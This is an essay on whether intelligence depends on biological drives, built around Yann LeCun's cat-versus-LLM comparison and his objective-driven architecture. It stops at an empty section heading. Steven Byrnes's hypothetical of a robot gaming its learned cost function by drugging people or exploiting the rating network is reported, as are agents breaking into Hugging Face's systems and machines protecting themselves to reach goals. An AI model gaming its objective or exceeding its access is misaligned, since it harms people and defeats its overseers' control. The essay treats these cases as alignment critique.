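# Intelligence and Biological Drives: What Comparing a Cat with a Language Model Shows about Machine Understanding

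## What the comparison says and what "separable" could mean

The computer scientist Yann LeCun says that a house cat understands more about the world than a large language model (LLM), even though only the LLM can write an essay. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces a February 2023 post in which he credited the cat with "way more common sense and understanding of the world than any LLM". The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he was still making the comparison at a Paris conference in July 2026. LeCun won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, in 2018 for his work on neural networks, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds a rival kind of system.

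It is hard to say exactly what the remark means. Mark Liberman, the linguist who discussed it on Language Log, added that "smart" can mean many things and that cats cannot summarise the news. Some people conclude from the remark that LLMs have no model of the physical world, some that words alone cannot carry meaning, and some that only a creature with needs of its own can understand anything. That last conclusion raises an older question, whether intelligence is separable from hunger, fear and the other drives of living things. The answer depends a good deal on what "separable" means.

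### How developers make an LLM

An LLM is a neural network, which is a large web of simple calculating units. Developers train it by adjusting the strength of the connections between these units. They first train it to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network converts each token into a list of numbers that roughly represents what the token might mean, and successive layers revise that list using the surrounding text. The list for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports gear, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The network uses the final lists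 to compute a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and slightly adjusts the connection strengths to improve the prediction.

Developers run this procedure over billions or trillions of examples and get a base model that continues text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they usually then train the base model on examples of the behaviour they want, and after that apply reinforcement learning. This gives a positive score to answers that human raters prefer, and to programs or mathematical solutions that pass a check for correctness, and adjusts the network to produce more outputs that score well. Reasoning models learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. An AI agent is a model with extra software that gives it, for example, a memory, a web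 browser or control of a computer, so that it can work through many steps towards a goal that a user has typed in.

The term "language model" now fits only loosely, because many of the strongest models also process images, sound or video as tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists systems for controlling robots as another type of general-purpose AI, although it judged that AI could not yet do basic housework through a robot. An argument that depends on LLMs having seen only text therefore applies to only some of them.

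### Drives, goals and rewards

A cat's body works to keep its temperature, blood sugar and other variables within the range in which it survives, a process called homeostasis. A cat that has not eaten since morning becomes hungry as its reserves fall. Hunger and fear are biological drives, which are states of a living body that push it towards what keeps it alive or lets it reproduce.

A goal is a state that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not the system needs it. The hungry cat has the goal of catching the mouse behind the skirting board, and it needs the mouse. A well-fed cat stalking a toy also has a goal, but it doesn't need the toy. A chess program has the goal of checkmate and, as far as anyone can tell, needs nothing.

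A reward is a number that tells a learning system how good an outcome was. For an LLM, developers decide what earns the number. Nobody hands out points to a cat, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a way in which a body could supply them. They treat the animal's internal state H as a point in a space with one axis for each regulated variable, and the ideal state as another point, the setpoint. The drive D(H) is the distance between the two. If a meal changes the internal state by K, its reward is the amount by which it shortens that distance:

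r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose, in invented units and the simplest version of the formula, that the cat's energy reserves are at 60 and should be at 100. The drive is 40. A mouse worth 30 units raises the reserves to 90 and lowers the drive to 10, so the reward is 30. If the cat's reserves were already at 95, the same mouse would raise them to 125. The drive would rise from 5 to 25, and the reward would be −20. The full formula raises the deviations to powers, so a mouthful can be worth more to a hungrier cat even when neither cat overshoots.

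Keramati and Gutkin then proved that, in their model, if an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that maximises its total reward also minimises its total deviation from the setpoint. The proof does not depend on a biological body, so a programmer could write the same equations for a simulated cat. The views differ on whether that cat would then have anything like hunger, or only a number that goes up and down.

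Embodiment is having a body through which a system senses and acts on the physical world. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body, as the cat does, but no biological drives, so embodiment doesn't require them. Grounding is the connection between symbols or internal states and the things they are about. When the cat hears scratching, something in its brain represents a mouse, and its past successes and failures at catching mice connect that state to real ones. An LLM has the word "mouse" and a vast record of how people use it, and philosophers disagree about whether such a record can connect the word to real mice. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that grounding requires some reality outside the symbols, but that a digital environment with consistent rules and consequences would be sufficient.

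### Intelligence, understanding and sentience

In his comparison, LeCun uses "smart" and "understanding" almost interchangeably, and discussions of it often shift from there to feeling. Intelligence here means acquiring and using knowledge to reach goals. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled a similar definition from some 70 others: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Understanding means grasping how things are connected or what words are about. Sentience means being able to feel things such as pain or warmth.

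A system might have intelligence, feeling or understanding without having the others. Chess programs beat every human player, which is a narrow form of intelligence, but hardly anyone supposes that they feel anything when they lose. A newborn kitten presumably feels cold and hunger but understands very little about either. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to calculate results correctly, but *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) recalls a long-standing criticism that they lack a conceptual understanding of what they are calculating.

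Understanding without sentience is the contested case. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) frames it as a question about the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. Those who say the zombie understands must be judging by something other than experience, such as what it can do, while those who say it doesn't are making consciousness a condition of understanding. The two answers lead to different research programmes, which people debating AI tend to conflate.

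Even with feeling left out, there is more than one standard for understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a domain as being able to answer questions about it satisfactorily. Mitchell and Krakauer set a higher standard, requiring concepts in the form of internal causal models that let a person predict, generalise and work out what would have happened otherwise. Keller and Eisenmann contrast ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding and note that a machine may satisfy one and fail the other. A cat cannot answer questions in words, so it understands nothing by the question-answering definition, unless actions such as a well-judged leap count as answers. LeCun's claim therefore makes sense only under a standard that an animal without speech can meet.

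### Three ways intelligence could depend on drives

The dependence might be historical, in that intelligence evolved to serve drives. Cats that hunted and fled more cleverly left more kittens, and so cat brains evolved to be better at both. Few people in the debate deny this.

It might be functional, meaning that intelligence needs something like drives to work. Without them, a system would have no basis for attending to one thing over another, or for counting any outcome as a mistake to learn from. Ma and Narayanan accept a mild form of this. They count motivation as part of intelligence because a system that only predicts has no ranking of better and worse states. But they allow that a goal set by someone else can supply the ranking, so an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent on their account. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) offers the stronger hypothesis that embodiment is necessary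 for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

The dependence might also be constitutive, meaning that having drives is part of what intelligence is. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the corresponding claim about the body, whose physical limits and metabolic demands are "not incidental to intelligence but constitutive of it". Applied to drives, this would mean that when a cat judges a smell worth following, the wanting is part of the judging, so removing it would not leave a purer intelligence.

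Imagining a machine without drives that does everything a clever animal does shows the difference between functional and constitutive dependence. If intelligence depends on drives functionally, nobody will ever build such a machine, and building one would refute the view. If the dependence is constitutive, the machine would only be imitating intelligence, and no display of skill could prove otherwise. *NeuroAI and Beyond* allows for this second view when it contrasts the "simulated" general intelligence that LLMs may already show with the "actual" kind.

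Historical dependence implies neither functional nor constitutive dependence. Writing seems to have begun largely as bookkeeping, but people can write poems without keeping accounts. Similarly, a mathematician who skips lunch to finish a proof is using a brain that evolved partly for finding food. She still has drives, so her case shows that intelligence can serve new ends but leaves open whether it could operate without drives. The fact that every undisputed example of intelligence is an animal doesn't establish either kind of dependence. *NeuroAI and Beyond* calls humans and animals "proofs by existence", but such a proof shows only that embodied creatures can be intelligent, not that nothing else can. Ma and Narayanan make the same objection to inferring from the organisms we know that intelligence requires an organism. Functional or constitutive dependence may still hold, but each needs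 its own argument.

A definition of intelligence can also settle the question before any argument. One definition in Legg and Hutter's collection makes intelligence an ability "of an organism", and another makes it "the mental ability to sustain successful life". Both exclude a lifeless machine. The psychologist Cyril Burt, by contrast, called intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral" and wanted tests to rule out the effects of a child's zeal. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests a middle position, treating embodiment as essential for understanding human intelligence while leaving the general concept open to agents with other bodies or none.

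So "separable" has a strong and a weak reading. If the dependence is only historical, intelligence could exist without any drives. If it is functional, intelligence might still be separable from biological drives, provided that a designed substitute can serve the same function. If it is constitutive, intelligence is not separable in either sense.

### Three conclusions drawn from the cat

A cat can deal competently with its surroundings, is in bodily contact with them and can die. A text-only LLM lacks the last two traits and, if LeCun is right, the first as well. The comparison alone cannot show which of these differences matters, so the conclusions people draw from it need separate evidence.

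The world-model claim is that LLMs lack the working model of the physical world that a cat has. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A cat judging a jump to a shelf appears to do something similar. Evidence for the claim would be LLMs giving good answers on familiar cases and incoherent ones just beyond them. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* describes an example, a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99 per cent of the time, but the map they reconstructed from its output contained invented roads and leaps across Central Park. The experiment shows that a model can give accurate answers without a coherent map, though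 not that every LLM lacks one.

Correct answers to new physical problems would count against the claim. Vafa gives the example of the order in which to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and grass, which he says an LLM gets right. It would be better evidence if researchers found a stable internal representation of the situation in the network and showed that the LLM's answers depended on it. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim to have shown that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If that holds up, it is evidence against size as the remedy, but it doesn't show that the LLM has no picture of the world.

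The grounding claim is that a system cannot get meaning from text without contact with the things the words are about. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate it with the word "tickle", which an LLM can use without ever having had the sensation. LeCun has also used the cat comparison to make this argument. Citi Newsroom, citing CNBC, quotes him attributing the systems' lack of understanding to their being "purely trained on text". A 2022 survey asked 480 specialists in language processing whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51 per cent agreed while 49 per cent did not.

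The grounding claim would be supported if models failed mainly on what people learn through their senses, and if sensory contact fixed those failures when more text did not. Competent, flexible use of words by a person or system that had never encountered the things they refer to would count against it. Models that process images complicate the test. According to The Next Web, LeCun holds that images turned into tokens and mixed with text still miss most of what matters. On that view, the dispute is about which kinds of contact are enough.

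The same result can be used to support both claims. Keller and Eisenmann describe a puzzle in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate" and a person has to guess what is inside. GPT-3.5, an older LLM, could handle that version but often went wrong when the bag was transparent, as if the person could not see through it. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what transparency implies. A defender of the world-model claim can argue that the model lacked the relevant physics, and a defender of the grounding claim can argue that it had no experience of seeing through things. A critic of both can reply that adding text to the prompt was enough to fix many of the errors.

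The need claim is that only a being with something at stake for itself can understand. Its best-known defenders hold that meaning begins with life, because only a living thing has to keep itself going. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world". She notes that when someone says it is raining, we assume they have felt rain on their skin and perhaps the frustration of forgetting an umbrella. Feeling the rain belongs to the grounding claim, but the frustration is closer to the need claim, because only someone who minds getting wet would feel it.

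The need claim would gain support if people who lost their bodily feelings or motivation also lost their understanding of how things work, not just the will to act on it. It would gain more support if machines that had to maintain themselves came to understand things that otherwise identical machines with assigned goals did not. A system with nothing at stake that met every standard for understanding we apply to animals and people would count against the claim. So would a machine of the kind LeCun wants to build, which learns from video and has no hunger, if it understood the physical world as well as a cat does. But a defender who holds that having needs is part of what understanding is can reject this evidence by saying that the machine only behaves as if it understood.

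Fair tests are hard to design. Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that science lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who also cannot explain themselves.

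## LeCun's case: the cat has a model of the world, and drives can be designed

LeCun has been comparing machines with cats since at least February 2023, when he said in a post that Language Log reproduces that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it could reach the level of humans, and that something big was still missing. A year later, in an interview in Dubai, he said that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some extent, and that he thought the biggest LLMs were much worse at this. In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he listed the same four abilities, but not drives such as hunger or fear, as essential to any intelligent system, and said that LLMs had none of the four, or only primitive versions.

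He also used the cat to dismiss worries about powerful AI. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, when a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote in May 2024 about the urgent need to control systems much smarter than people, LeCun replied that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

Later developments have weakened LeCun's claims about reasoning and planning. In a 2026 BBC interview, summarised in DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, he granted that LLMs are very good at programming and mathematics. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he also described systems that reason by generating many possible chains of steps and using a second network to pick the best. He considers these "no longer pure LLMs", so whether LLMs can reason now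 depends partly on what counts as an LLM. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is hard to see how they could have done so without some ability to plan, at least inside a computer.

LeCun now argues mostly from the physical world, and he often compares animals with robots instead of LLMs. He told the BBC that no robot understands the physical world nearly as well as a rat, according to SigmaLive's *The future of AI*. At the Paris conference in July 2026, he pointed to the absence of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, as The Next Web reported. Robots are a fairer comparison because an LLM without a body has never had the chance to jump onto a shelf, so a cat's greater skill at it shows little. A robot has cameras and motors, so if it still does worse than a rat, the lack of a body cannot be the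 whole explanation. Clumsy hands and poor sensors could explain some of the failures, though.

### Counting synapses and bytes

In Dubai, LeCun supported the comparison with a calculation. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons, each with about 2,000 synapses, or connections to other neurons, for a total of about 1.6 trillion. He treated synapses as equivalent to parameters, which are mostly the adjustable connection strengths in an LLM. GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters, about a ninth of the cat's total. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion each, or 1.76 trillion, slightly more than the cat's total. LeCun argued that if machines are already the size of a cat's brain and still less intelligent, they must be missing some idea rather than more size.

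The argument's weak point is that it equates synapses with parameters. Liberman replied on Language Log that a synapse, together with the branching cells it connects, is much more complicated than a single parameter, and that this probably matters. If one synapse is equivalent to ten parameters, the cat has the equivalent of 16 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-4, and size might explain the difference.

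Several of Liberman's readers objected that much of a cat's brain controls its body, for example by keeping its heart beating and coordinating its walk. This objection helps LeCun's case. If only a tenth of the brain did the thinking, GPT-4 would be about eleven times larger than that part and, in his view, would still understand less than the cat. But it isn't obvious which parts of the brain to exclude. The circuits that control a jump may be part of how a cat understands jumping, which is the kind of understanding LeCun has in mind.

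Published neuron counts for cats also differ, partly because some researchers count the whole brain and others only the cortex, its outer layer. If a count were off by a factor of two, the cat's brain and GPT-4 would still be roughly similar in size. But nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, and the answer could change the comparison completely.

LeCun's other calculation compares the text used to train an LLM with what a child has seen by age four. He has given at least two versions, the earlier on the Lex Fridman Podcast and the later in an interview clip that Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) describes.

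| | March 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text for training an LLM | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes |
| A child's vision by age four | 16,000 waking hours × 20 megabytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes | 16,000 waking hours × 2 megabytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child compared with LLM | about 50 times as much | about the same |

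The arithmetic is correct. Sixteen thousand hours is 57.6 million seconds, which at 2 megabytes a second gives 115 trillion bytes. But between the two versions, LeCun cut his estimate of what passes along the optic nerve tenfold, and his estimate of the text rose fivefold. These changes erased the child's fifty-fold lead, yet LeCun's conclusion stayed the same. It must therefore depend on the idea that what children see contains something that text leaves out, rather than on the totals.

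Fridman objected that language is compressed, so a byte of text may carry far more knowledge than a byte of vision. By LeCun's later figures, a child who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, the size of 2.4 billion tokens of text, but nobody would say the child learns as much about the world as that text contains. The calculation also leaves out whatever children and kittens know at birth as a result of evolution.

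LeCun accepts that visual data is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works. Redundancy also helps a learner, which can predict the next moment of a scene only because it resembles the last one. His proposed system would learn from errors in such predictions. Counting bytes shows that a four-year-old has taken in plenty of data, but it can't show whether text contains enough information to build a model of the physical world.

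### A machine that plans by avoiding discomfort

In his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun set out what he thinks is missing. Meta AI, his employer at the time, had published a shorter account a few months earlier, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). His design has six modules, which are easiest to follow through an example.

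Suppose a robot is tidying a kitchen with 20 per cent of its battery left. The perception module uses the robot's cameras and other sensors to estimate the current state of the world, including where the robot and the charger are and how much power remains. The actor module proposes a sequence of actions, such as tidying for another ten minutes. The world model predicts the state that would follow from each action. The cost module then scores the predicted states for "discomfort", and the actor changes the sequence to lower the score. Once it has found a good sequence, the robot carries out only the first action, looks again and repeats the process, because the predictions may have been wrong.

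If s is a state of the world, a is an action and f is the world model, each prediction has the form

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

In simplified form, the actor looks for the actions that minimise

IC(s(1)) + IC(s(2)) + … + IC(s(T)) + V(s(T))

IC, the intrinsic cost, is the immediate discomfort of a state. LeCun wants designers to fix it in advance so that learning cannot change it. V is an estimate, made by a part called the critic, of how much intrinsic cost will follow the last state the robot has considered. The critic does learn, by comparing its estimates with the costs that followed, using a short-term memory of past states and their costs.

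Suppose, in invented units, that each of the next two steps of tidying has an intrinsic cost of 1, and that each of two steps towards the charger has an intrinsic cost of 2 because the kitchen stays dirty. On intrinsic cost alone, the robot would keep tidying, since the total is 2 for tidying and 4 for going to the charger. But the robot has run out of power before, and its critic has learned what usually follows a low battery. The critic adds 10 to the cost of tidying and 1 to the cost of going to the charger. The totals are now 12 and 5, so the robot goes to the charger.

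The remaining module, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the final cost, and then adjust the action to lower it. The actor therefore doesn't have to try out sequences of actions at random. For longer tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. A cook making crêpes, for example, decides to fetch flour, milk and eggs before working out how to move a hand towards the flour. Each higher-level decision becomes a target for the level below.

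An LLM on its own does no such search over predicted outcomes. It produces one token, adds it to the text and produces the next. LeCun told an audience at Brown University in April 2026 that acting without being able to predict the consequences is bad and may be dangerous. But his own design was far from complete. The Meta account left open how to train the critic and the configurator, and exactly how to use the memory.

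### Predicting the fall but not the direction

The world model is the hardest part to build. An LLM can assign a probability to every token in its finite vocabulary, but nobody has a practical way to do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to train systems to predict video in full detail, with little success. If a camera pans across a room, a system might predict that a wall and a lamp will come into view, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet. When it has to predict every pixel anyway, it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

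In his BBC interview, LeCun illustrated the problem by standing a pen on its tip. Even a small child knows it will fall when he lets go, but nobody can tell which way. According to DCNews, he said an LLM would make a single prediction and probably get it wrong. This understates what LLMs can do. By his own account they assign probabilities to many possible continuations, and they can also state that the direction is unpredictable. The example is a stronger objection to systems that try to generate the next frame of a video.

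His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let x be a video clip of a hand letting go of the pen and y the clip that comes next. A network called an encoder turns each clip into a list of numbers, and another network, the predictor, predicts the list for y from the list for x. Developers train the system to reduce the difference between the predicted list and the actual one. The system doesn't have to reproduce the picture, so the encoder can leave out whatever is impossible to predict. The list for y might record that the pen has fallen but omit where it is pointing. The predictor can also take an extra input that represents whatever x leaves undecided. Varying this input gives a range of predictions, such as the pen lying to the left or to the right.

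Such a system can make perfect predictions without learning anything if the encoder gives the same list for every clip. Meta AI describes one remedy, a method called VICReg, which requires the numbers in the lists to vary from clip to clip by at least a set amount and to be as independent of each other as possible. The encoder then has to keep a good deal of information about the clip, but can still discard what the system can't predict.

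LeCun thinks this kind of discarding is at the root of both science and intelligence. His example, in his conversation with Manyika, is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but leaves out the positions of its molecules. A cat presumably does something similar when it looks at a shelf. It needs to know whether the shelf is within reach and will hold its weight, but it can ignore the grain of the wood.

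There is some evidence that the approach works. According to the abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, a 2025 model called V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms that picked up and placed objects, planning towards a picture of the desired result. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of both LeCun and LLMs, is not convinced that JEPA provides a world model at all. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he argues that a world model must contain explicit, structured knowledge about things like time, space, causality and objects, which a system can look up and reason with. He regards JEPA as just another opaque neural network. But LeCun only requires a world model to predict the next state from the current state and an action. A cat could meet that standard, but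 nobody knows whether its brain contains anything like the explicit knowledge Marcus requires.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). He uses the phrase for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, not only for human-level intelligence. The company is based in Paris, with Alex LeBrun as chief executive, and in March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) lists industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care among the intended uses of the company's technology. Investors take the idea seriously, but they may be wrong. LeCun himself told the Brown audience that within five years people might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence.

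### Drives without evolution

LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring drives with it. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published in Scientific American in 2019, says that intelligence supplies the means of reaching a goal but not the goal. Intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, just as a ram's horns let it fight for rank but don't make it want rank. People expect clever machines to want to dominate because humans are descended from primates that used intelligence to gain status. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive. AI systems did not evolve that way, so Zador and LeCun concluded that these systems don't need such an instinct and could serve whatever goals people gave them.

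Zador and LeCun draw their evidence mostly from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans are largely solitary, although males of both species sometimes fight over mates. They suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. This argument is reasonable for dominance, but it doesn't extend to drives in general, because elephants and orangutans still get hungry and try to stay alive. A machine without a survival instinct might also protect itself, since staying in operation could help it reach some other goal.

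Yet three years later, in the 2022 paper, LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could include "pain" when a force overloads its body, "hunger" when its power runs low and "instinctive fears" of dangerous heat or chemicals. The designer could add drives to stand up and walk, explore new situations and seek human company. LeCun also expects machines of this type to have the equivalent of emotions. Pain and hunger would correspond to the current intrinsic cost, and fear or elation to the critic's estimate of future cost.

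LeCun's 2019 claim that intelligence does not determine which goals a system has is consistent with his 2022 proposal that engineers install those goals. Wollowski (2024), in slides summarising the 2022 paper, quotes his aim of building machines whose behaviour comes from "intrinsic objectives" and not from external rewards. So LeCun accepts that an autonomous machine needs something that functions as a drive, because without a cost the actor would have no basis for choosing one action over another, but he thinks a designed substitute can serve that function. His "hunger" resembles Keramati and Gutkin's drive, which measures how far an animal is from its ideal internal state, but LeCun's designer can attach a cost to anything, such as a dirty kitchen.

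By 2023 LeCun was calling the design "objective-driven AI" (LeCun, 2023), and in 2025 he used it to answer Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had shared the Turing Award. Hinton had told a conference in Las Vegas that people would not be able to keep machines more intelligent than themselves permanently subservient, and had proposed giving the machines nurturing instincts so that they would care for people as a mother cares for a baby. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. As the machine's equivalent of instincts, he would build in subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not running people over or swinging an arm about near them while holding a kitchen knife.

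LeCun added that evolution gave many species an instinct to look after their young, and that as a side effect they sometimes look after helpless animals of other species, including ones they might otherwise eat. For LeCun, this shows that hard-wired drives can produce kindness. It also shows that a drive can extend to things it did not evolve for, and such side effects could be harmful.

### Writing the drives down

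The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what code to put into the intrinsic cost module to make a machine kind or controllable. He doesn't think the task is impossible, since something in most human brains already produces kindness, but he says no one has worked out how.

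Byrnes tries to fill in the details himself to show the difficulty. Suppose developers record video from a robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby person is happy, in pain or praising the robot. They train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and put it into the intrinsic cost. The robot then has a lower cost when the people around it seem happy and grateful. But it might achieve an extremely low cost by strapping people to beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, so that they thanked it again and again in their delirium. It might also discover that videos with certain odd textures make the frozen network give very high ratings, and spend its time making them.

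Planning makes such errors more likely. The actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, so if the network wrongly gives a strange situation a low cost, the search tends to find it. The critic can make the same mistake about plans that are unlike anything in its training data. LeCun recommends fixing the intrinsic cost in advance to stop the machine's behaviour from drifting, but this would also make any mistakes in it permanent.

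Hunger is much easier to specify than empathy. A designer can have the robot measure its battery's charge and penalise a low reading. Pain from an overloaded joint is similar, because a sensor can measure the force. Empathy depends on what somebody else thinks and feels, which no sensor measures directly. Even the rule against running people over requires the robot to recognise a person lying under a blanket. So designers may well be able to give a machine a cat's simplest drives, but the drives LeCun relies on for safety remain an unsolved problem.

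LeCun seems untroubled. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in incidents like the Hugging Face break-in did what people had asked, and that their developers had built insecure enclosures for them. He may be right about those cases, but Byrnes's worry is precisely that a machine will do what its designers wrote down rather than what they meant.

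Byrnes and LeCun do agree that intelligence can be combined with many different drives, which is the point that matters most for the cat. Byrnes fears a highly intelligent machine with the wrong drives. That fear makes sense only if the two can be combined this way, and LeCun's design assumes the same. A developer could connect a world model to a cost function based on the battery and later replace that function with one based on dirty dishes, and the model's prediction of what happens to a dropped plate would not need to change. V-JEPA 2 planned its movements with only a target picture as its goal.

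This is why LeCun's cat supports the world-model claim and not the need claim. The comparison with robots could support either, since a defender of the need claim could blame a robot's failures on the fact that it doesn't have to eat to stay alive, as a rat does. LeCun blames the lack of a good world model, and he proposes that machines learn one from video and other sensory data. He also accepts a mild version of the grounding claim. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though a simulated one would be enough. He comes closest to the need claim when he suggests building in curiosity, which would lead a machine into more varied situations and so give its world model more to learn from. But a machine with that drive could go for years without anything new and not be harmed.

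## The case that intelligence comes from the need to stay alive

For people who defend the need claim, the trouble with such a machine is that nothing would harm it. They think that understanding begins with having something to lose. Their argument goes like this:

1. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself from what it takes in, or it dies.
2. So some things are good for it and others are bad for it.
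3. So its surroundings matter to it.
4. So it can pick out what is relevant from everything else that is going on.
5. Understanding grows out of this ability to pick out what is relevant.

A hungry cat in a kitchen at night hears the fridge humming, a tap dripping and a mouse scratching behind the skirting board. It ignores the fridge and the tap and creeps towards the scratching, because its energy reserves are running down and eating the mouse would restore them. A recorder on the worktop picks up all three sounds equally well, but none of them matters to it.

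These steps explain how things could become relevant to a living creature. They don't show that a machine must have needs to understand anything, because things might become relevant in some other way. Defenders of the need claim have to rule that out. Enactivists, a group of philosophers and biologists, start their argument from the living cell. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio starts from feelings about the body, and the philosophers John Haugeland and Hubert Dreyfus start from caring.

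### A cell that makes itself

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), argued that simple organisms already contain the beginnings of mind. He based this on metabolism. A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, but a cat has to keep replacing its own. The cells lining its gut, for example, last only a few days, and it makes new ones from its food. The cat can lose any particular bit of matter, but it always needs more. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, quote Jonas's remark that an organism that ever became the same as the sum of its matter would no longer be alive. They conclude that even the simplest living things have their own point of view, because they have to avoid dying.

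They trace part of this idea to Immanuel Kant, who contrasted organisms with artefacts. A kettle's purpose comes from the people who use it, and its parts don't make one another. A cat's heart pumps blood to its lungs, and its lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart beating. Kant called such a thing "both cause and effect of itself", but he thought it might seem to have a purpose only because human minds have to view it that way. Jonas thought the purpose was real, because people know from their own experience what it is to want to go on living.

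In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact description of self-making, which they called autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components it needs to keep running, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes help make the molecules of the membrane that holds them close enough together to work. If the membrane bursts, the enzymes drift apart and can no longer repair it. An LLM doesn't make its chips or its electricity, and its parameters could sit in storage for a year without changing.

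Maturana concluded from his work on the biology of knowledge that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and that this holds for organisms without a nervous system too. Stephen Hicks' *Chilean scientist Humberto Maturana on the biology of knowledge* reproduces the passage. Thirty-odd years later, Evan Thompson made the same claim in *Mind in Life* (2007), writing that "where there is life there is mind."

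Thompson gives the example of bacteria that swim towards sugar. The sugar has the same chemical structure whether or not anything is there to eat it, but it is food only because the bacteria can metabolize it. The bacteria thus give the sugar a significance it would not otherwise have. Enactivists call this sense-making and regard it as the simplest form of cognition.

Varela and Thompson had introduced the word "enactive" with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that a creature brings forth a world of significance through its own activity, rather than forming a picture of a ready-made one. One of their examples was a computer program called Bittorio, a ring of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and bump into random 0s and 1s. Under one rule for updating the cells, the ring changed its overall pattern in response to odd-numbered runs of bumps but not to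 even-numbered ones. Odd-numbered runs were special only because of how the ring responded to them. But Bittorio had no needs, so the example shows that a system's structure can make some events significant to it, not that the significance has to come from need.

### Getting nearer to death

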